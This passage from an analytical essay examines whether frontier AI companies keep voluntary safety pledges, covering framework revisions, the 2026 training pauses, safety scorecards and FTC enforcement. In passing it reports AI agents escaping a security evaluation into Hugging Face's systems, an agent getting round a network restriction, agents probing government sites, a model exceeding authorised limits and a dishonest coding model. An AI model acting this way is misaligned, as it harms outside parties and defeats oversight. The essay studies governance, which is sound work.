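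This agreement was separate from the White House and Seoul commitments. A company that had released no important model since the summit could not yet have broken it, but any company that had released one without giving access had missed its chance to comply. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, given the dispute. The government replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", so companies had little to fear from the government if they withheld the access they had promised it.

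The Seoul text is less strict on this point. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google broke no clear rule by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British institute only after release. OpenAI and Anthropic provided models to the US institute both before and after release, under agreements for which Wang and colleagues gave them passes. Two direct competitors thus took a burdensome step that the White House list describes only as something to "work toward".

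In 2026, OpenAI delayed telling Australia that one of its autonomous AI agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The White House commitments mention sharing information with governments, but set no deadline and do not require companies to notify the government affected by an incident. Under the Seoul text, companies should share confidential details with trusted actors as appropriate. The text mentions home governments, which for OpenAI means the United States.

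The delay therefore broke no clear promise in either text, although it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of sharing information about dangerous capabilities. A prompt notice would have taken little work, but it would have brought publicity and possibly an investigation. Because the promise was vague and keeping it had these drawbacks, both schools would have expected poor compliance, so the case doesn't show which is right.

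### The pauses of August and September 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work they had strong commercial reasons to continue. This is the most important evidence against the view that companies keep only easy promises.

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

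On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned frontier run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

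The second pause was broader. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it was responding to an agent that had got round a network restriction during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

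On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's restraint was narrower. In a 31 August post on its alignment and security work, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

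The August pauses probably delayed each company by weeks without making it give up a product. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra seems a larger sacrifice, because rivals went ahead with new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement on that model.

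A pledge plausibly caused the August pause. The pause stopped work that lacked the stronger controls, which is roughly what OpenAI's framework and the Seoul text both call for when a model may have reached the Critical level. The link is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the reported reason was a general failure to stay within limits, not a breach of a named threshold, and few businesses would want to buy a model with that fault.

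The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pauses more than the commitments did. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Seoul text more than two years earlier, but the pauses came within weeks of serious failures, and in the September case within days. The two explanations are compatible, because a framework can determine what a company does once an incident has revealed a risk. A company without a framework would still have needed to stop its agents from attacking outsiders, but it might have halted less other work.

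Both companies paused the activities most likely to harm third parties, such as training and testing agents that can use tools. Fear of liability would produce much the same behaviour, because a victim of another breach could sue, and the company would find it hard to argue that it had not known about the danger. Ordinary engineering caution would too, so what the companies paused does not show which of the two motivated them.

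Regulation was a real but mixed threat. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating several AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. But President Trump promised on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, so a strict new federal law did not look imminent. The inquiries may have worried the companies more than the prospect of a new law.

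OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Fearon's argument suggests that a company would ask for such rules if it feared that less careful rivals would undercut it. A company might also do so if it expected rules anyway and wanted to shape them.

Neither school fully explains the pauses. They contradict a crude version of the enforcement argument, in which companies make serious sacrifices only when they face a formal penalty. However, OpenAI still faced possible punishment from investigators and courts if another incident occurred. The managerial school can point out that the companies paused because they lacked the capacity to contain their agents reliably. But the companies discovered this when outsiders were harmed, after the pledges had already required them to assess such risks.

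## Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

A company that does not want to meet a requirement in its safety framework can breach the requirement or change the framework. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and revise its approach, provided it explains why. All 12 frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 provide for updates. States usually need the other parties' consent to amend a treaty, but a company can weaken its framework on its own and remain fully compliant.

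### How compliance stays level while depth falls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company promises to release models with advanced knowledge of biology only if its filters block 99% of requests for help with weapons. Without the promise it would have blocked 90%, so the promise has a depth of 9 percentage points. A year later, the filters on its next model block only 95%. Releasing the model would breach version 1 of the company's framework, so it first publishes version 2, which requires 95%. The following year, it lowers the requirement again before releasing another model.

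| Release | Version in force | Required | Depth | Blocked in practice | Complies with version in force | Complies with version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 99% | 9 points | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 2 | 95% | 5 points | 95% | Yes | No |
| Third | 3 | 90% | None | 90% | Yes | No |

The company scores 100% on compliance every year, although by the third year it is doing only what it would have done without a promise. Scoring all three releases against version 1 would show two breaches. Researchers could score safety frameworks this way, holding one version fixed, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year.

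Measuring against a fixed version has its own flaw, because it counts every change as a loss. If the company had found that checking users' identities stops more attackers than a stricter filter, version 2 might be safer even though its written requirements are looser. Researchers therefore also have to look at what changed and why.

Something like the second release happened at Anthropic in 2024, on a very small scale. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in its record of changes to the policy, that it completed one round three days late. Version 2.0 then extended the interval to six months, which would have put the same evaluations well within the limit. Anthropic said it made the change because the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, and the three-day delay probably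 harmed nobody.

Anthropic disclosed four such shortfalls with version 2.0. It changed or clarified the rule for three of them, including the late evaluations. In the fourth, testers had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic began tracking the gaps.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The changelogs in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and in version 3.4 record these main changes:

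| Version | Date | Loosened | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; an ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Anthropic must show that a model is well below the thresholds; a new threshold for speeding up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
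| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower protection against insiders | None |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause; several thresholds removed | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | None clear, though two thresholds changed | More power for Anthropic's oversight trust |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; a narrower threshold for AI research | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

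Anthropic made the spring 2025 changes just before it needed the rules. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people with basic technical training from using a model to make weapons. In March it had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it reached the current one, a promise that would have come due around then.

Version 2.2 took effect in the same month. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its security standard covered. Anthropic defined these as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model's weights, which makes them the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft. The argument has merit, but it would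 have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it six months earlier.

The largest change was that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not protect a model well enough, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable models. Anthropic expected this to be rare.

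Version 3.0 instead separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which GovAI notes had been part of Anthropic's own plans for more capable models.

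Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks. In the second case, Anthropic would match their level of safety before continuing.

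The second condition is hard to meet, and Anthropic has no duty to wait when the evidence is missing. If four rivals each had an independent 50% chance of providing such evidence, all four would do so only about 6% of the time.

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. GovAI notes in its comparison that a footnote in version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so Anthropic could already have loosened its restrictions by citing competitors. In 2026 the default changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if others adopt strong safeguards or if it has a clear lead.

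Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival uses, if it could do so at a similar cost. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies continuing mainly by comparing itself with its rivals, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its shareholders and helps choose the board. GovAI knew of no other frontier company that explained such decisions in a structured way.

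The Seoul text may not permit Anthropic to remove its promise to pause. It allows companies' "approaches" to evolve, but the promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold is one of the commitments, not an approach to meeting one. On this reading, Anthropic could move its thresholds but not drop the pause. Anthropic could reply that it still promises to pause in some situations and that the text lets it decide which risks are intolerable, including by comparison with what rivals have released.

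### OpenAI's framework and the rival clause

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The version of 15 April 2025 lets OpenAI release a model with "High" capabilities once safeguards sufficiently minimise the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 version rated a model's risk after safeguards, so good enough safeguards could already have lowered a dangerous model's rating to medium.

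The clause about competitors was a clearer loosening. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Fortune reported that this could apply even to a model with "critical" risk.

The reasoning behind the clause is that once a dangerous model is available, a second one adds little danger. That may be true of a single release, but if several companies have such a clause, the least careful of them can free the others from their promises, and each can truthfully say that it added little danger. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI estimates that risk itself.

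OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for a tracked risk. Among other things, the harm must be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria and said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service.

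The 2023 version had set a critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument for removing the category unconvincing, though he accepted that much of the response to the risk had to come from society. After the change, no level of persuasive ability could by itself breach the framework. Persuasion has since returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet regulatory obligations.

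Other parts of the 2025 version were more demanding. OpenAI began to require a report on whether its safeguards were adequate, alongside its existing reports on capabilities. It made AI self-improvement a separate risk category and started work on newer problems, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as setting stronger requirements for minimising risk.

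The framework's hardest test came in August 2026, with the Astra model. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical threshold for hacking until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had largely imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* noted that the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework a month earlier.

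OpenAI did not move the threshold to release a product, though it looked as if it might. When it assessed Astra in August, it used almost the same definition of Critical as in April 2025. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It could have redefined Critical first and avoided the most alarming label in its framework.

The rewrite's requirements for later models are less clear. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞. Training takes place without an internet connection, and operators can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These safeguards are more specific than most of the 2025 framework, but they control how OpenAI works and cannot replace a rule about when it must stop.

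### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0 by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending it to cover manipulation, models that act against their developers' intentions, and models used only inside the company. The institute also asks Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

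Meta's framework of February 2025 made one of the firmer promises. If a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would "stop development". At that time the framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. By mid-2026 the institute credited Meta with provisions on loss of control and a more detailed account of how it identifies risks, but also listed Meta among the companies that had weakened their pause pledges.

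In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the two companies' frameworks. Any weakening therefore either came later or changed the conditions for a halt without removing the halt provisions entirely.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The claim that retreat is widespread comes mainly from the institute's *AI Safety Index*. Seven experts on technical safety and governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, all available by 3 June 2026. Each expert could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

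The table combines the grades in the Future of Life Institute's summary with the survey responses reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score, where A is 4.0 | Grade for safety framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
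| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Its reviewers called this moving the goalposts and thought it undermined safety frameworks generally.

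Anthropic gave up its pause promise between the two editions, but its overall grade stayed at C+ and its framework still had the best grade. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the loss, or the reviewers may have been judging Anthropic against competitors that promised even less. Either way, a reader who followed only the overall grades would have missed the change.

The grades warrant caution. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The four companies that did not answer the survey also received the four lowest scores. They may be less safe, or the panel may have had less evidence about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers add the safeguards. eWEEK cautioned that the scores do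 not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

These criticisms matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause pledges. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy and see that the promise is gone. People can still disagree about how serious the loss is, and a panel with different views might have given more credit for the new reports.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said the leading companies had "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols. The word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which announced version 3.0 in a long post.

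### The companies' case for revising

In that post, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had written its first policy when language models were essentially chat interfaces. It had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but by 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and newer models were already available by the time such a study finished.

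A rule based on such tests may be too strict or too lenient, so a policy that no one may revise could force a company to stop for a harmless model or let it release a dangerous one. Strict rules can also distort the tests. GovAI notes that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold under its old policy, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

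Anthropic's other main argument is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic also cited slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. According to the RAND research institute, the strongest security level in its study is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

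In the competition argument, one of the parties describes the problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified. A promise to pause unilaterally is deep but has no penalties behind it, so their theory predicts that it will not last. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before a competitor had forced it to choose.

The argument's weakness is that any company can make it. It justifies continuing only if the company really is safer than the rivals that would overtake it, and each laboratory is likely to believe that about itself. The argument also implies that Anthropic should press hard for binding rules on everyone, and GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning suggested.

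In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, thought the original strategy of making specific promises had been a mistake. Two GovAI writers were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They may be right, but that would mean the old promise to pause was shallower than it looked even while it was in force.

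### Telling learning from retreat

Timing is the easiest thing to check, and a loosened rule is more suspicious if the company changed it just before it would have applied. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. That ability was a threshold in its safety policy, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of models pursuing their own aims. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

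Companies learn most about a rule when they first try to apply it, so the timing of a change does not by itself prove a retreat. Anthropic did publish a report on its newest model's sabotage risks that covered some of the same issues. A better sign is whether a company applies the old rule to the current model and changes it only for later ones, as OpenAI did when it declared Astra Critical. The company then gives up the immediate benefit of the change.

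Advance notice would make this easier to see. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 that same day. If new versions took effect, say, 90 days after publication and did not apply to models already in training, the company in the invented example could not have rewritten its framework to release its second model.

Published reasons help if outsiders can check them. Outsiders can test Anthropic's claim that three months was too short for good evaluations, because if it was true, the evaluations should have improved afterwards. But GovAI noticed that version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation. Under the Seoul text, companies should give reasons for changes, so failing to explain a change like this may itself fall short of it.

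A company that is learning should find that some of its rules were too loose and others too strict. Anthropic's early revisions tightened some rules by adding thresholds and loosened others by lengthening intervals. Since version 2.2, most of the additions have concerned reporting and oversight, while most of the losses have concerned what Anthropic must do before it trains or releases a model. This looks more like retreat than learning, although better reports could make further retreats easier to notice.

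The strongest test would be an outside review of the changes themselves, but none of these revisions appears to have had one. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy's yearly outside review covers only procedure, so a company could pass it a month after lowering its requirements.

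## What makes companies keep a voluntary pledge

There is no public record of a company paying a fine or losing a contract because it broke a White House or Seoul commitment. But a breach may still lead customers and staff to leave, legislators to demand documents, and US consumer protection agencies to treat a public safety promise as a claim about a product. In the 1996 model, a deep promise holds only if the punishment for breaking it is at least as large as the company's gain from cheating, and the punishment must be larger still if the company might escape it.

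### Customers, staff and investors

Most customers would learn of a breach from journalists, or from watchdogs that compare a company's policy with its published test results, and would then have to care enough to buy elsewhere. Anthropic's sales offer a rough test, because in February 2026 the company dropped its general promise to pause. It sold $11.6 billion in the first full quarter afterwards, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The number of organisations paying it at least $100,000 a year rose from under 1,000 to nearly 12,000 in a year. Anthropic might have grown even faster had it kept the promise, and it changed the promise openly instead of breaking it. But if customers punished the company, the effect was too small to notice.

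Staff can detect more than outsiders because they see tests that the company never publishes. They can also take their skills to a rival. Jan Leike did so in 2024, when he left a senior safety post at OpenAI for Anthropic, complaining that safety had come second to products. Speaking out is riskier than leaving. In October 2026, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to an AP report carried by KSL. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the firings may discourage others from reporting a breach. There is no public estimate of how much such departures harm a laboratory.

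Investors gained a new way to act when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company needs to sell shares to the US public. Investors can sue over false statements of important facts in it, so safety claims there carry more legal risk than the same claims in a blog post. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the filing lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its risks.

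But investors may also object when a company keeps its promises. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits. The founders keep control through a special class of share, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors who disagree with the company's choices will therefore have little say in them, though they can still sell their shares.

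### Why a bad name in one field may not spread

Downs and Jones (2002) argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that breaking one agreement usually does much narrower damage to a state's reputation than political scientists often assume. If every breach made a state a less trusted partner in all its agreements, breaches would be rarer than they are, and a state's record would differ less from one agreement to another.

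The loss a party takes by keeping a promise rises and falls, and the party complies while the agreement is worth more to it than the loss at the time. In an invented example, a company values its good standing under a safety pledge at 3 and a contract with its largest customer at 10. A rival's new model then raises the loss from any delay to 5. The company breaks the pledge but would still accept the same delay to honour the contract, so a customer who understands this has no reason to worry about the contract.

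When a party breaks an agreement, observers should therefore expect less of it only in agreements that expose it to similar burdens and that it values no more than the one it broke. Downs and Jones cite the United States, which paid its NATO bills while it was behind on its United Nations dues. Officials at each organisation responded to how the United States treated their own organisation.

Applied to AI companies, the theory predicts that a broken safety pledge will make a company's other safety promises less credible but hardly affect its sales. xAI is a useful case because it missed its own deadline for a framework, reported late on Grok 4 and then released a coding model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty. Its parent company, SpaceX, nevertheless raised record capital when it listed in June 2026, according to Yeni Şafak. This only weakly supports the theory, because investors were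 also buying a rocket business. The White House also accepted xAI's signature on the Joint Commitment that September. The theory does not predict that, because xAI's record should have made its new safety pledge less credible. Perhaps the administration did not know of the record, or cared more about having every large developer sign.

Downs and Jones also expect newcomers to protect their reputations more carefully, since partners have no separate records to judge them by. xAI, founded in 2023, does not fit this prediction either.

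Concern for their commercial reputation should give AI developers much more reason to keep promises to control agents than promises to test for weapons knowledge or to publish the results. A business that lets an AI agent into its own systems has good reason to worry if the developer cannot keep its agents inside a test environment, because the same fault could harm the business. Few customers have a similar reason to worry about a late report on biological risks.

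The theory assumes that people keep track of who broke which promise, but the public may instead distrust the whole industry. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* found that three-quarters of Americans think AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm. People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors an incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, careful companies share the damage caused by a careless rival, which weakens the rival's penalty.

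### Scorecards and letters from legislators

Public scoring, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, makes companies easier to compare but relies mainly on what they publish. No figures are available on whether a low grade has led customers or staff to leave a company.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, relied less on company disclosures. Its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan an attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator eyes AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used an older version of ChatGPT. The companies had promised to look for such weaknesses, not to eliminate them, so the result did not prove a breach. Because all four did badly, the result put none of them at much of a disadvantage to the others.

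Legislators can add pressure, but a company risks little by refusing them if they cannot compel an answer. After 60 British parliamentarians wrote to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company named its outside testers but did not adopt the reporting timetable the parliamentarians wanted. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and can issue subpoenas from 3 January, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, and Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings on the covert tests. Several other inquiries that members proposed in late November concern chip exports, surveillance and Google's products in schools, not the pledges of 2023 and 2024.

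### Losing government business

A government can stop buying from a company without waiting for a court. In the clearest example so far, the US government used this power against a company for keeping its limits, the opposite of what the enforcement school would want. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Anthropic's filing also describes a suggestion that the government could use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make the company drop the limits.

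The government was punishing Anthropic for keeping to a self-imposed limit. Downs and Jones would probably call this a linkage penalty rather than a loss of reputation. A linkage penalty is meant to hurt a party until it changes its conduct. A buyer that thought a supplier unreliable would be unlikely to try to force it to keep supplying.

Anthropic says that keeping its usage limits cost it revenue, though press accounts of the filing give no amount. This is some of the best evidence that a company will keep a costly promise without a penalty for breaking it. It is not direct evidence about the White House or Seoul commitments, because the limits came from Anthropic's own usage policy, and dropping them might have lost it staff and customers who approved of them. Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause in the same month, so it gave outsiders reasons both to trust and to doubt its commitments.

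The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that the Joint Commitment still leaves the government free to choose its penalties. The text does not specify what sanctions a signatory could face, or whether a good audit would protect it. A company has less reason to comply if it might be penalized anyway.

### How a public promise becomes enforceable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. No law has to require a company to make a promise, but once it has made one in the course of business, breaking it can be deceptive. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

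1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what the consumer bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone suffered a loss.

In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that GeoCities, a website host, had misrepresented how it used members' personal information. Safe Harbor, a programme for moving data from Europe to the United States, was voluntary, but the FTC could test a company's claim to belong to it. In 2014 twelve companies settled charges that they had falsely claimed to hold current certificates under the programme.

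A case against Google resembled the AI pledges even more closely. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them for advertising in certain ways, and it belonged to an industry group with a voluntary code on disclosure. The FTC alleged that Google's tracking contradicted both. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012, about what it earned in four hours that year.

Google paid because it was already under an FTC order over an earlier privacy complaint. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 and Twitter $150 million in 2022 after the FTC accused them of violating such orders. A company that has never been under an FTC order can therefore expect its first broken promise to bring years of supervision and some bad publicity,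 but probably no large fine.

The FTC has also acted against a company that rewrote its promise. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, promised not to rent out customers' personal information, rented it out anyway, and then changed its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information the company already held. The settlement required Gateway to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. An AI company that loosens its framework before releasing its next model is in a safer position, because customers have not given it anything under the old terms that they cannot take back.

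Much of the wording in the White House and Seoul texts would fail the test. It is hard to prove that a company did not "work toward" sharing information, and a chatbot buyer may never have heard of the promise. A precise rule in a safety framework is more likely to pass. xAI's limit on dishonesty was clear enough to check, and a programmer might well avoid a coding model that lies in most test cases. But xAI could argue that its framework only said it "may" use such limits, and that it had published the model's actual rate of dishonesty.

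If the FTC enforced safety promises strictly, companies would have more reason to write "may" instead of "will", or to take old pledges off their websites. Compliance would then improve partly because companies had promised less.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News reported that the agency had opened the investigation that summer (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). An official told ABC News that the agency is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

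In mid-October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no legal action against either company and given no date for the testimony, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported.

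The requests suggest two possible cases. Marketing materials would help prove deception. Records of incidents and safeguards fit a charge of unfairness, which requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Unfairness does not depend on a promise, so a case on that ground would show that companies are penalized for harm, not for breaking pledges. Press accounts of the investigation do not mention the White House or Seoul commitments.

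The agency's independence is also in doubt. President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and only two of its five seats are filled, both by Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the president's AI task force. A company may reasonably conclude that its risk of punishment depends on both its conduct and its relations with the White House.

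Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also includes METR. METR helped examine the companies' incidents, and the FTC may only want its records. But if outside evaluators come to expect subpoenas, some may be reluctant to write down what they find, which would make breaches harder to detect.

Eight state governments went further on 14 October, suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws and accusing it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They want financial penalties, and Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing and on developing self-improving models until more safeguards exist, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The suits mainly concern harmful conversations, not frontier safety pledges, but if a court granted Arkansas's request, the restrictions would be deeper than most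 of OpenAI's voluntary commitments.

### Help instead of penalties

The managerial school would look first at whether companies know how to comply. The Frontier Model Forum can help by publishing shared methods for testing models and writing safety frameworks, which make tests easier to design and vague promises easier to interpret. Its members have also agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, which gives each of them a reason to stay.

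Government institutes can provide skills that even a rich company lacks. In 2025 the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Nobody had to threaten the company, because it wanted a secure product. Such help should work best where a company already wants the result.

The forum's members scored much better on the White House commitments than other signatories, but most of that gap probably has other causes, such as their size. The forum depends on its members for money and is poorly placed to discipline them. A company can also build frontier models without joining, as xAI did.

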